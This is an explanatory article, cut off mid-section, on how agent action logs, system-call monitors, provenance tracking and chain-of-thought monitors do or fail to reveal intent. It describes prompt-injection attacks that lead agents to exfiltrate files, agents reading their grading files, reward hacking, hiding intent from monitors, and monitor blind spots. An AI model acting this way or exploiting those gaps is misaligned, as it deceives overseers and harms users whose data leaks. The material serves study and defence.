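# Reading intent from the action logs of AI agents

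## The layers of an agent's record and the gap between actions and intent

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that the text the model generates causes actions on a computer, such as editing a file or sending an email. These actions leave records in the agent's own software, in the operating system, on the network and in whatever the agent changed. Companies keep such records to find faults, detect attacks and work out afterwards who was responsible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that agents' audit trails must contain more than the model's output, so that a whole chain of decisions and actions can be reconstructed. A person who reads such a trail usually also wants to know what the actions were for, which is much harder to get from a log because the same upload can be a backup or a theft.

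### How the loop works

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent into a model that reasons, a framework that executes tools, and a control loop that assembles prompts and tracks state. The loop starts by sending the model its instructions, the user's request and a list of available tools. The model then generates tokens, the short pieces of text that it reads and writes. Some tokens make up the chain of thought, which is reasoning the model writes before it acts or answers. Others make up an answer to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request for the software to do something, such as run a command or open a page. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's next input. This repeats until the model produces an answer with no tool call.

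The model acts on the computer only by sending requests, which the surrounding software executes. The request and its effects therefore leave separate records, which can disagree. A trace is any time-ordered record of an agent's behaviour, and a layer is a level of description at which someone can keep a trace. The transcript is the trace that the agent's own software keeps, containing the instructions, the model's text, the tool calls and their results. Telemetry means the records that machines and networks make automatically and independently of that software.

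### One backup at every layer

Suppose a user is about to rework a project in a folder named atlas and asks an agent to back it up first. The agent lists the storage destinations set up on the machine, finds one named "offsite", packs the folder into an archive and copies the archive there.

In the model's output this amounts to a few dozen tokens. The chain of thought might run: there is a destination called offsite, so I will archive the folder and copy it there. A tool call follows, with the name of a tool (here bash, a program that runs typed commands) and one argument, the line to run:

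```
tar -czf /tmp/atlas.tgz atlas && rclone copy /tmp/atlas.tgz offsite:
```

In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) propose a format for session logs with separate entries for the prompt, the chain of thought, each tool call with its arguments, the result and the agent's reply.

Bash splits the line into two commands. The first uses tar to pack the folder. If that succeeds, the second uses rclone to copy the archive to remote storage. Rclone gets the server's address by looking up "offsite" in its settings file. That address appears in neither the command nor this session's transcript.

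The layer below the command consists of system calls, which are requests a program makes to the kernel, the core of the operating system, whenever it needs to open a file or a network connection. On Linux, a call named execve starts a program, openat opens a file and connect opens a network connection. If the folder has 1,400 files, tar makes at least an open, a read and a close call for each, more than four thousand in all, before rclone makes its one connection to (say) 203.0.113.24. These calls include details that the command leaves out, such as the name of every file, so a reviewer could find out that a list of customer passwords went into the archive. But nothing in the calls identifies the operation as a backup.

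Network equipment keeps a coarser record. An entry for this flow would list the two addresses and ports, the start and end times, and the number of bytes sent in each direction, perhaps 60 million outbound. If rclone encrypts the connection, the contents are unreadable from the network.

The last layer is the change itself and its description. After the backup, there is a new file on the remote server and a leftover archive in a temporary folder, and the project is unchanged. The description is the agent's closing reply to the user, "Backed up the project." Kainan and Hershman complain that the git log, the history that programmers keep of their code, shows what changed and not what an agent did. After a backup, it shows neither. When the task is to write code, this layer consists of the changed lines and a written description, sometimes with a semantic diff, which describes how a change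 affects the program's behaviour.

### The same trace with two owners

The server at 203.0.113.24 could belong to the company that owns the project, with an administrator having entered its address under "offsite" in the settings file a week ago. It could also belong to a stranger who got into the file that same day and entered the same address. The chain of thought, the command, the four thousand system calls, the flow entry and the closing reply can all match character for character in both cases. A reviewer with a perfect copy of everything the agent and the machine did during the session could not tell the two cases apart.

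The evidence for the difference is in records that other people keep: the hosting provider's customer records, the settings file's edit history if there is one, and any written company rules on where its data may go. Knowing who owns the address is not enough, because a firm may have fully authorised nightly transfers to a storage company's server, while an employee who copies a project to the firm's own server may have no permission to do so. The reviewer needs to find out who controls the address and who authorised sending this archive to it.

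Security researchers use the term "semantic gap" for the distance between what a low-level record contains and what a reviewer needs to know about its meaning. Zheng and colleagues built AgentSight to narrow this gap by pairing an agent's model traffic with the system calls that follow. Pairing would not help with this backup, because the model traffic and the system calls are the same whoever owns the server.

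In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that records can't settle a claim if the same records could exist whether the claim was true or false. The proof considers a rule that reads the records and returns a verdict on a claim such as "the archive went to a destination that the company had approved". The rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false. If two possible histories leave the same records, the rule receives the same input and has to return the same verdict for both. When the claim is true in one history and false in the other, either "supported" or "contradicted" would be wrong in one of them, so a sound rule must return "undecidable". This applies to any rule, so a better model reading the same logs would have the same limit.

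A record that the agent did not write is more helpful. Zhao works through a constructed case in which a firm's agent emails documents to outsiders, and the firm's policy requires a person to approve each attachment and recipient beforehand. An authorisation server, which the agent does not control, issues the approvals. For one email, the server logged at 10:02:11 that a named user had approved sending that attachment to that recipient. Four seconds later, the mail gateway logged the delivery of a file with a matching fingerprint. The agent's log agreed with both, so this email met the policy. Another email went to a press address, and the only sign of approval was a confirmation in the agent's own chat interface. The server's log was complete for the period and held no approval, which is enough to contradict the firm's claim that a person approves every such email. For the backup, the equivalent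 would be an approval that names the destination server and the archive's fingerprint, logged before the upload in a system the agent does not control.

In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) approaches the problem from a legal perspective and argues that reviewers can answer a yes-or-no question from a record only if the record's content determines the answer. They cannot tell from a plain action log whether protected data left a controlled environment, because the entry for an upload contains neither the legal class of the data nor which side of the boundary the address is on. Janssen proposes adding such labels to records, along with the relations between events, such as which permission covered which act and whether it was still valid at the time. The need for relations is clearest with more than one agent. Suppose one agent may read confidential documents about a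 merger and another may send messages to a trading desk. Each acts within its permissions, and neither log shows whether information passed between them. Janssen concedes that the criterion may be trivial if existing records already contain these labels and relations. A planned test with three panels of experts has no published results yet, so it is unknown how often missing labels or relations prevent real reviewers from reaching an answer.

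A labeled record can still be false, and its accuracy depends heavily on who writes it. A common safeguard is a hash chain, in which each entry includes a fingerprint of the previous one, so that later edits show. Zhao cites an experiment in which Dai and colleagues injected 28 omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the log that the agent's software kept about itself flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. The chain can reveal changes to existing entries, but it cannot supply an entry that the software never wrote or correct one that was false from the start.

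### Whose intent

Writers on agents use "intent" to mean at least three things, and much confusion comes from switching between them. The user's request is the text that started the agent. The agent's stated reason is what the model wrote about its purpose, in its chain of thought or in its reply. The inferred aim is what a reviewer concludes from the pattern of actions, regardless of what the user or agent wrote. Zheng and colleagues use the word for intercepted prompts and responses together, which covers the request and the stated reason but not the inferred aim. Kainan and Hershman's format for signed evidence has an optional "intents" field for short descriptions, such as the coding task at hand. The field holds a statement about purpose, which may be mistaken or false no matter who or what fills it in.

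In the backup example, the request, the agent's stated reason and the intent behind the actions can differ in several ways. An employee who is about to leave for a competitor might point "offsite" to a private server and then type the same request as anybody else. The request is worded innocently and the agent's stated reason accurately describes what it is doing, but the user is stealing the project. Or the agent might come across a web page with a hidden instruction to use a new address. The user's request is still for an ordinary backup, but the actions serve whoever wrote the page. An agent might also copy the project for its own purposes and give "backup" as the reason.

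In the case of the stranger's edited settings file, intent is benign in all three senses. The user wanted a backup, the agent gave a backup as its reason, and it acted as an agent making a backup would. Only the stranger meant harm, and the stranger appears nowhere in the session. A reviewer who asks only whether the agent meant harm will correctly conclude that it did not, but will miss the theft. Approvals have a similar limit. In Zhao's email case, even the full set of records does not establish what the approving user understood or intended.

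### Insufficient summaries and uninformative traces

Reviewers don't read four thousand system calls for every backup, so they work from summaries or from the alerts of a monitor, which is a program or model that reads traces and flags some of them. A wrong decision can then have two quite different causes.

A summary is insufficient for a decision when it fits two traces that a careful reviewer, after reading each in full, would decide differently. In the session above, the agent used a destination already on the machine. In a second possible session, the agent reads the web page with the hidden instruction, adds the page's address as a new destination and copies the archive there. The summary "Backed up the project" is true of both, but anyone who read the second trace in full would stop the agent and ask questions.

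That information was lost in the summarising, and a better summary, such as "copied the project to an address taken from a web page", would keep it. How much detail a summary needs depends on the decision it informs. "Backed up the project" is enough for a user who only wants to know whether to start the rework. A faithful summary keeps every fact that would change the reviewer's decision and adds none, so its writer, human or model, has to know in advance what the reviewer will be deciding.

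A trace is uninformative when it is about as likely under a harmful aim as under a benign one. The measure is the likelihood ratio:

$$\mathrm{LR}(t)=\frac{P(t\mid\text{harmful aim})}{P(t\mid\text{benign aim})}$$

By Bayes' rule, the odds of a harmful aim after reading the trace equal the odds before reading it multiplied by this ratio. If the ratio is near 1, reading the trace barely changes the odds. A summary of *t* can't fix this, because it is based only on *t*. "Harmful aim" here has to cover the aims of anyone whose purpose the upload serves, including the stranger.

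Suppose, using invented figures, that one upload in a thousand serves a thief. If thieves and honest users produce the same archive-and-upload trace, the ratio is 1, and reading the trace leaves the reviewer's estimate at one in a thousand. Suppose the reviewer then learns from outside the session that the company has never sent anything to this address before, which is true of 90 percent of thefts and 2 percent of honest backups. The ratio is now 45, and the chance of theft rises to about 4 percent. That justifies a phone call to the user, but not an accusation.

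The same arithmetic can show whether another layer is worth keeping. The ratio for a command and its system calls together is the ratio for the command multiplied by the ratio for the calls given the command. If the command produces the same calls whether a thief or an honest user runs it, the second factor is 1, and four thousand extra entries add no evidence about intent. If the calls include opening a folder of login keys that the command does not need, the factor may be very large. A lower layer is therefore worth storing mostly when it records something a reviewer would not expect from the layers above it.

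Weak evidence can also add up across sessions. Twenty independent sessions with a ratio of 1.5 each give a combined ratio above 3,000, but sessions with a ratio of exactly 1 add nothing, however many there are. A thief who understands this will stick to actions that honest users perform every day. The ratio is also hard to estimate because confirmed harmful sessions are scarce and what counts as ordinary differs between companies. An upload to an outside server is much stronger evidence at a firm that normally makes none than at one that makes dozens a day.

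Under Zhao's stricter standard, a claim remains undecidable if a single honest history fits the records, even when the trace has a ratio of a thousand. An auditor who has to certify a claim needs that strictness, but a security team can use rough ratios to choose which of ten thousand sessions to open first.

### What software and law record by default

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring data, has conventions for recording what generative AI systems do. The April 2026 text of its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires the record of a tool call to contain the operation's name ("execute_tool") and, if the call failed, the type of error. It recommends including the tool's name and, where available, its type, its description and an identifier for the call. The arguments and the result are opt-in. So are the model's instructions,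 inputs and outputs, because they are often large and may be sensitive. On default settings, the log of the backup would show when the agent ran a tool named bash but not the command. The only attribute specifically for reasoning in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* is a count of tokens. The project has since moved these conventions to a separate repository, where they are still in development according to the vendor TrueFoundry, so the fields may change. Zhao points out a similar omission in a draft on agent identity from the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body. The draft's minimum audit fields include the action that the agent requested but not the arguments, such as a recipient, that determine the action's effect.

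The EU AI Act does not fill this gap. *Article 12*, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events ..." over their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to monitoring the system once it is on the market, and to monitoring by the organisations that use it. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where they include the start and end of each use and the people who verified a match. It names no layer, so it leaves open whether a provider should log reasoning text, tool calls or system calls. The duty does not yet apply. The amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, sets the date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and at 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk under Annex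 I, which covers regulated products. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) notes that organisations using such systems will have to keep the logs for at least six months. Whether an agent falls under the duty depends on its use, and an agent that only backs up code probably would not.

Technical standards could supply the missing detail, but the two that Zhao lists, ISO/IEC 24970 and the European prEN 18229-1, were both still drafts in September 2026. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual log of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors falls short of the article's requirements where people and AI systems share the work, because it omits who held authority at each point and who made the final decision. On Janssen's narrower reading of the article, a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty and still be useless as evidence that a human could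 have stepped in, which is the concern of the Act's separate Article 14 on human oversight. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) attributes the difficulty to audit models that assume one application and one transaction. When several agents share a task, an auditor has to match up logs from different components, clocks and organisations before asking who authorised an action and for what purpose.

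## System-call monitoring from 1996 to AgentSight

Security researchers have studied system calls for longer than any other layer at which an agent could be logged. A program can do damage only by making system calls, and the kernel can record them whatever the program writes in its own log. By the mid-1990s, researchers were looking for attacks in the system-call records of mail servers and printer queues. Their results are a good guide to how much a reviewer can learn from a list of calls alone.

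### Learning a program's normal behaviour

In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) based their approach on the immune system, which reacts to whatever it does not recognise as part of the body. They profiled programs that run with administrator rights, because these can do more harm than ordinary programs and have a narrower range of behaviour. Most earlier detectors of unusual behaviour profiled users, whose habits change.

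The researchers first record a program's system calls during normal use and slide a short window along the record. For each call, they store in a database which calls came one place later, two places later and so on, up to the end of the window. They then slide the same window along a new trace and count the pairs of calls that are missing from the database. The method uses only the names and order of the calls, not their timing or arguments, so it cannot distinguish opening a password file from opening any other file.

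Their worked example has a window of four calls and takes these eight as normal:

```
open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close
```

(Mmap makes a file or a block of memory available to the program, and getrlimit asks how much of a resource it may use.) The database then contains:

| Call | One place later | Two places later | Three places later |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | read, getrlimit | mmap | mmap, close |
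| read | mmap | mmap | open |
| mmap | mmap, open, close | open, getrlimit | getrlimit, mmap |
| getrlimit | mmap | close | (none) |

Suppose a new trace is the same except that its fourth call is open and not mmap. Four pairs are now missing from the database: open followed by open three places later, read followed by open two places later, open followed directly by open, and open followed by getrlimit two places later. For a trace of *L* calls and a window that looks *k* places ahead, the number of pairs to check is

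$$k\left(L-\frac{k+1}{2}\right)$$

which here is 3 × (8 − 2) = 18. Four mismatches in 18 make a rate of 22 percent. A single changed call disturbs several pairs at once, so the measure is quite sensitive.

Most of the experiments used sendmail, a program that delivers mail on Unix machines. The researchers wrote 112 test messages to cover its normal range of work, such as forwarding, bounced mail and messages of different lengths, and recorded more than 1.5 million calls. With a window of six, these produced only about 1,500 distinct pairs, and almost no new ones appeared after the first 3,000 calls. Other programs, such as a web server and a file-transfer client, differed from the sendmail database in roughly 5 to 32 percent of pairs, so call order alone was enough to tell one program from another.

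The researchers then traced real attacks on sendmail and on the printing program lpr, along with two failed attacks and one harmless fault. With a window of six, they found:

| Trace | Mismatches | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Attack that makes sendmail append text to a protected file | 95 | 4.1% |
| Attack that overflows a buffer through the system log (four runs) | 137 to 470 | 1.5% to 4.2% |
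| Attack through an old mail alias named "decode" | 24 | 0.3% |
| Attack that makes lpr overwrite a file | 12 | 1.4% |
| Two failed attacks on sendmail | 36 and 157 | 0.4% and 1.7% |
| Two mailboxes that forward to each other (no attack) | 58 | 1.8% |

Every attack produced some mismatches. But the forwarding loop, an honest mistake, scored higher than the successful "decode" attack and one of the overflow runs, so no threshold on the percentage would catch all the attacks and ignore the loop. Forrest and colleagues set no threshold and measured no false-alarm rate. Their normal traces score zero partly because they added each new mismatch to the database while building it. For *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (1998), Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji later collected normal behaviour from live use as well as from synthetic tests.

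The 1996 paper acknowledges that the method would miss some intrusions. An intruder who logs in with somebody else's password makes ordinary system calls. A program also makes ordinary calls when an intruder grabs its file just before the program restricts access. Later research showed that attackers could also evade such detectors deliberately.

Agents pose a further problem for the method. Forrest and colleagues expected it to work because a program's code rarely changes and makes its system calls at fixed places, but an agent's behaviour comes from commands that a model writes anew in each session. The tools an agent runs, such as tar, still have stable profiles, so their call sequences can reveal when one has been subverted. But a thief who steals a project through an agent's backup does not need to subvert tar, so its call sequence would not reveal the theft.

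### Where the term "semantic gap" comes from

A second weakness of monitors that run inside the operating system is that an intruder who takes over the system can switch the monitor off. In 2001, Peter Chen and Brian Noble of the University of Michigan proposed moving the operating system and its applications into a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, and keeping the log in the layer underneath. An intruder with full control of the virtual machine still could not reach the log.

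The drawback is that the layer underneath handles disk blocks and network packets rather than files and users. Chen and Noble called this the "semantic gap". To find out which network connection caused a change to the password file, an analysis tool would first have to work out which disk blocks make up that file, which would mean duplicating part of the operating system.

A tool can often close that gap by applying the same rules as the operating system, because file systems follow known formats. Papers on agents have since extended the term to cover purpose, for which no format exists. The trade-off that Chen and Noble described still holds. Moving the recorder away from the software it observes makes the record harder to tamper with but also harder to interpret.

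### Rare attacks and false alarms

Even an accurate detector can be useless if attacks are rare enough. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* applies a familiar result from medical testing to computer security. The fallacy is to judge an alarm by the test's accuracy and forget how rare the condition is.

Suppose that one agent session in 100,000 is harmful, and that a monitor flags 99 percent of harmful sessions and 1 percent of harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a flagged session is harmful is

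$$P(\text{harmful}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{0.00001\times0.99}{0.00001\times0.99+0.99999\times0.01}\approx0.001$$

In 100,000 sessions, the monitor raises about a thousand alarms, and one of them is real. An alarm is strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 99 in the terms of the previous section, but the odds before the alarm were 1 to 99,999. Even if the monitor detected every attack, only about one alarm in a thousand would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor would have to cut its false alarms to about one in 100,000 harmless sessions.

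Axelsson reached a similar figure for a small office network that writes a million audit records a day and has two intrusions, each affecting ten records. With perfect detection, two thirds of alarms would be real at a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, and about 2 percent at a rate of one in 1,000. Axelsson took research on operators in power stations and other plants to suggest that most people have lost faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings are false, and distrust even the real ones.

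Some detectors of that period came near the required rate. One of the better performers among the published results Axelsson compared was a statistical model trained on system-call sequences from privileged Unix programs. These were fixed programs, like those Forrest and colleagues had studied, so the result is weak evidence about agents, whose normal behaviour varies much more.

The first input to the calculation, the share of agent sessions that are harmful, is a guess. If it were one in 1,000, about 9 percent of the alarms would be real, and a small team might be able to investigate them. The effect of a false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is measured per event or per session. If a monitor wrongly flags 1 percent of events, its errors are independent, and a harmless session has 500 events, it will flag at least one event in more than 99 percent of harmless sessions.

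### How AgentSight joins model traffic to system calls

Zheng and colleagues designed AgentSight to record an agent's network connection to the model and its system calls to the kernel, because these two boundaries stay fairly stable while agent software changes often. The agent's code needs no changes. AgentSight uses eBPF, a Linux facility that lets an administrator load small programs into the kernel and run them whenever a chosen event occurs. Cui, Gu and colleagues explain in *Agent-Warden* (2026) that the kernel analyses each program before loading it and rejects it unless it can establish certain properties, such as valid memory access.

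The first group of probes captures the conversation with the model. The TLS protocol encrypts this traffic on the network, so AgentSight attaches to the two functions in the encryption library that the agent's software calls to send and receive data. It copies the prompt just before encryption and the reply just after decryption. Replies often arrive in fragments, which AgentSight puts back together.

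A second group of probes captures kernel events, including program starts, file openings and network connections. Recording these for the whole machine would bury the agent's activity in unrelated events. AgentSight therefore tracks the programs that the agent starts, directly or through other programs, and discards all other events before they leave the kernel.

The two streams then have to be joined. AgentSight combines three signals:

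- Process ancestry links an event to the agent if the program responsible descends from the agent's own process.
- Timing links it to a particular model reply if it follows that reply within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- Argument matching links the two if a file name, web address or command in the reply reappears in the arguments of a later system call.

Suppose the model replies with a command to download a file from a certain address, and 200 milliseconds later a shell started by the agent runs a download program with that same address. All three signals agree, so it would be unreasonable to doubt that the reply led to the download.

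Finally, AgentSight formats the joined trace as a log and passes it to a second language model, with instructions to act as a security analyst. AgentSight's output is this model's written explanation and confidence score.

### What the AgentSight tests support

The main security test was a prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that an agent reads while working. Zheng and colleagues asked a coding agent to download and build a C project. The project's README file pointed to a web page with a hidden prompt that described sending the machine's user-account file to an outside server as a build step. The agent sent the file. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, which covered the whole path from the web page to the upload. The second model gave the trace a high attack score because the agent's actions did not fit its stated goal.

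Cutting 521 events to 37 makes a trace far easier to read, but the paper does not test whether the merging dropped anything a reviewer would have needed.

Two further cases concerned faults and coordination. In one, a research agent called a search tool with the wrong arguments, received an error and kept repeating the same call. The second model correctly identified the loop. In the other, AgentSight followed six coding agents working on one repository and recorded 3,153 events after merging. The trace showed that some agents were waiting for others to release locked files. This is useful for engineering, but the record is again too long for most people to read, and the test did not include an attack.

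All three are single cases. Zheng and colleagues chose situations where there was something to find and did not run the second model on a large set of ordinary sessions, so AgentSight has no measured false-alarm rate. The model's confidence scores have no known relation to how often it is right. By Axelsson's arithmetic, a monitor that detects one injection may work well, or it may raise a thousand false alarms for each real one.

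The performance evidence is also limited. AgentSight added 3.4 percent to the time an agent took to study a repository, 4.9 percent to a code-writing task and 0.4 percent to a compilation, with three runs of each task in each condition. The advertised overhead of "less than 3%" is the average of these. For the code-writing task, the difference was 1.1 seconds on a task of about 23 seconds, and a language model's timing can easily vary by more than that between runs. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured AgentSight again on similar tasks, with five runs each, and got 4.5, 2.5 and 1.7 percent. An overhead of a few percent seems a fair estimate.

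A more basic problem with the linking method is that closeness in time does not establish causation. If a long compilation is still running when the model sends its next reply, the compiler may open files within half a second of that reply. Because the compiler also descends from the agent, two of the three signals would then tie those files to the wrong reply. Argument matching can correct some of these errors, but it helps little when a reply only tells the agent to run a script and the relevant file names are inside the script. Zheng and colleagues write that the signals together "definitively establish causal relationships", but this claim is too strong, and they did not test it on traces with known causes.

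The stream that AgentSight treats as "intent" also mixes different people's aims, because it contains everything the model reads. In the injection test, the user's aim of building a project and the attacker's aim of obtaining a file both appeared in it as ordinary text. The second model had to work out which text came from whom, and it succeeded because the upload clashed with the user's request. The departing employee's request for a backup would not have produced that clash.

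### Following files after the agent has stopped

Several groups published successors in autumn 2026. Bao and colleagues focus on actions outside both AgentSight's time window and the agent's process tree. In their main example, a compromised agent writes a script and schedules it to run hourly. An hour later, after the agent has finished, the system scheduler starts the script, which connects to the attacker. AgentSight's filter would discard these events because the scheduler does not descend from the agent. The delay is also thousands of times longer than AgentSight's time window.

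AgentLoupe deals with this by attaching a label to each exchange with the model. A program started by the agent inherits the label. When that program writes a file, the kernel-side monitor labels the file, and any program that later opens the file gets the label too. The network connection an hour later therefore still has the label of the exchange that led to the script. In the test, AgentLoupe traced the connection back through 165 log entries. In a second test, it linked two sessions, the first of which had written a malicious instruction into a file that the second read at startup.

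The labelling added 4.5 to 8 percent overhead and risked marking too much. If every program that touches a marked file becomes marked, the label can eventually spread across much of the machine. AgentLoupe limits this by starting a new label with each independent prompt. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured how often labels spread too far or fail to spread. Their claim that AgentSight would miss both attacks follows from AgentSight's design, and they list a direct comparison as future work.

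Cui and colleagues built a similar file-tracking system that leaves out the model's traffic. They tested it on two kinds of processor with two ways of storing the labels. It reconstructed a prepared chain of events in all 30 runs of each combination, with an overhead of 0.2 to 3.5 percent. The chain was the same each time and the researchers knew it beforehand, so the test measures reliability and gives little evidence about unfamiliar attacks. The labels also disappear when the machine restarts, so a patient attacker could wait for a restart. Cui and colleagues state that their system does not recover intent.

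### Measured detection rates in 2026

Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) went back to fixed rules in *AgentSpy*. They point out that text planted by an attacker can mislead a language model acting as judge, and their rules check only system calls. The rules raise an alarm when, for example, a program opens a private login key or contacts a host the task does not need.

In one of their examples, an agent checking a bibliography loads a "skill", a folder of instructions and scripts for a type of task, to which an attacker has added a script. The transcript shows only one tool call, which runs a script whose name suggests it refreshes a cache, and records that it finished without error. The underlying system calls show that the script also opened the user's private login key and connected to an unknown server. Unlike the backup's four thousand calls, these indicate that something is wrong,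 because checking a bibliography doesn't require reading the key.

Bühler and colleagues tested the rules on five types of attack hidden in skills, running each task five times with the malicious instruction and five times without it. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs with the instruction. The rules caught 14 of these attacks and raised no alarm in the other 32 runs. All four missed attacks were of one type, in which the script added an attacker's server to the list of places where a project can send its code. No rule applied because the script changed a file in the agent's permitted workspace and nothing left the machine during the session.

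No false alarms in 32 runs is encouraging, but a monitor that wrongly flags 9 percent of harmless runs would produce that result about one time in twenty. Showing a false-alarm rate near one in 100,000 would take several hundred thousand harmless runs.

The same group also used system calls to look for behavior that was odd but not an attack. They selected 88 combinations of task and model in which the agent had passed every test in three separate runs. Two assessors examined summaries of the commands, files and network hosts involved, and found activity unrelated to the task in 16 of the 88. In six, the agent had read the files used to grade it. System-call records are well suited to catching this because they show which files a program opened. But when the purpose of a run was unclear, the assessors turned to the agent's transcript.

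Bühler and colleagues found no significant slowdown from monitoring in 12 comparisons, each with ten monitored and ten unmonitored runs. In eight of them the agent was faster with the monitor on, which can only be chance. The standard deviation between runs of the same task ranged from 7 to 85 percent of the median time. With that much variation, three runs per task are far too few to measure an overhead of 3 percent, which is another reason to treat AgentSight's figures as rough.

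Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google or Google DeepMind, ran the largest test so far in *Tether*. Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, infers from the system calls what the command did, and applies the changes to the real file system only if a written policy allows them. Like AgentLoupe, it keeps labels on files. Suppose an agent may upload a status report but not the company's inventory. It uploads the report, copies the inventory into it, and then uploads the report again. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether allows the first and blocks the second because copying the inventory changed the report's label.

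On recorded sessions from two benchmarks for coding agents, Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7 percent. Sistla and colleagues ran the same sessions through a monitor from Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, which uses a language model to judge each command before it runs. With default settings, the Claude Code monitor caught 315 of the attacks and wrongly stopped 155 of the harmless runs. It missed attacks inside scripts, whose behaviour was not apparent from the command line.

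Tether's perfect score covers only sessions in which the system could trace and model every action, and the researchers had refined their policy using traces from the benchmarks. Most of the 74 false alarms were debatable. In 50 of them, the agent had edited a protected system file that the task had not asked it to touch, which a cautious administrator might want to know about. Another 17 came from actions such as searching a whole disk for a word, which opens every file on it, including secret ones. The system calls did not show whether the agent had used anything in those files.

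Sistla and colleagues cite Axelsson's argument and accept that most of the actions Tether blocks in real use would be harmless. If one session in 100,000 is harmful, a false-alarm rate of 4.7 percent means about 4,700 false alarms for each real one. Blocking an action and asking the user takes less work than opening an investigation, so a rate that would overwhelm a security team may be tolerable for a tool like Tether, at least if users keep reading the questions.

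Sistla and colleagues judged that no such policy could cover a further 28 percent of the sessions they analysed from one benchmark, and 22 percent from the other, because those sessions could only be understood by reading content. For example, an agent that plants a flaw in a source file it has permission to edit makes the same kinds of system call as one that repairs the file.

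## Monitoring reasoning text compared with monitoring actions alone

Two agents that make the same system calls may write different reasoning beforehand. A monitor that reads the chain of thought can use that difference if the model writes down what it is about to do. OpenAI has run many of the experiments on how much reading the reasoning helps a monitor. Its 2025 results clearly favoured reading the reasoning, but GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, writes less of the information a monitor needs.

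### Cheating on coding tasks

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published an early comparison in March 2025, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They had a second model read the reasoning of coding agents and look for reward hacking, which means earning a task's reward without doing the task. Tests usually decide the reward in coding tasks, so an agent can cheat by changing the tests or by writing code that only passes them.

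*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that a monitor that read the agent's reasoning was substantially better at detecting hacks than one that saw only its actions, meaning commands, edits, test results and the finished code. A written plan to get around a test is strong evidence of a hack, but an edit to the test is weak evidence on its own, because an honest agent also edits a test that is wrong. A weaker general model was also able to monitor a stronger reasoning model, which matters because the developer of the strongest model has nothing stronger to monitor it with.

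The "obfuscation" in the title refers to what can happen when developers train a model against its monitor. Davies and Bearman (2026) explain in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that penalising certain content in the reasoning pressures a model to hide bad intentions and carry on with the behaviour. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns of a less obvious version, in which software reruns an agent until the monitor gives no warning. Suppose an agent cheats every time and the monitor misses one cheat in ten. If the misses are independent, there is a 65 percent chance that a cheat gets through within ten attempts.

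### How OpenAI scores a monitor

In December 2025, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI turned this kind of comparison into a set of standard tests, in *Monitoring Monitorability*. An agent performs a task, a second model answers a question about what the agent did, and a grader supplies the correct answer. The researchers vary whether the monitor sees the reasoning, the actions or both. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reruns the tests and describes three types:

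- In an intervention test, the researchers change something in the agent's environment, such as adding a hint, and ask the monitor whether the change influenced the answer.
- In a process test, the task has few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that only certain theorems can solve, and the monitor has to identify the steps the agent took.
- In an outcome-property test, the monitor has to predict something measurable about the output, such as whether the agent cheated on a coding task.

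The score has to punish both missed cases and false alarms. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, who use the same tests, define the "g-mean" as the geometric mean of two rates. One is the true positive rate (TPR), the share of cheating runs that the monitor flags. The other is the true negative rate (TNR), the share of honest runs that it leaves alone. OpenAI reports the square of the g-mean, which is simply their product:

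$$\text{g-mean}^2=\text{TPR}\times\text{TNR}$$

Suppose an agent cheats in 100 of 200 runs, and the monitor flags 80 of the cheating runs and 10 of the honest ones. It catches 80% of the cheating runs and correctly passes 90% of the honest ones, so its score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flagged every run would score 0, and one that flagged half the runs at random would score about 0.25. The score doesn't depend on how common cheating is, so it suits comparisons between models but doesn't account for Axelsson's problem of false alarms when cheating is rare.

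Intervention tests need another step, because nobody can tell from a single run whether a hint caused the answer. Suppose a model picks a certain option in 20 of 100 runs without a hint and in 60 of 100 with a hint that points to it. At least 40 of the 60 answers then seem to be due to the hint. The monitor reads the reasoning behind all 60 and finds the hint's influence in 18. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, derive the same measure of sensitivity as Guan and colleagues:

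$$R=\frac{p_{\text{hint}}-p_{\text{no hint}}}{p_{\text{hint}}}=\frac{0.6-0.2}{0.6}\approx0.67,\qquad \text{sensitivity}=\min\left(1,\frac{\pi}{R}\right)=\frac{0.30}{0.67}\approx0.45$$

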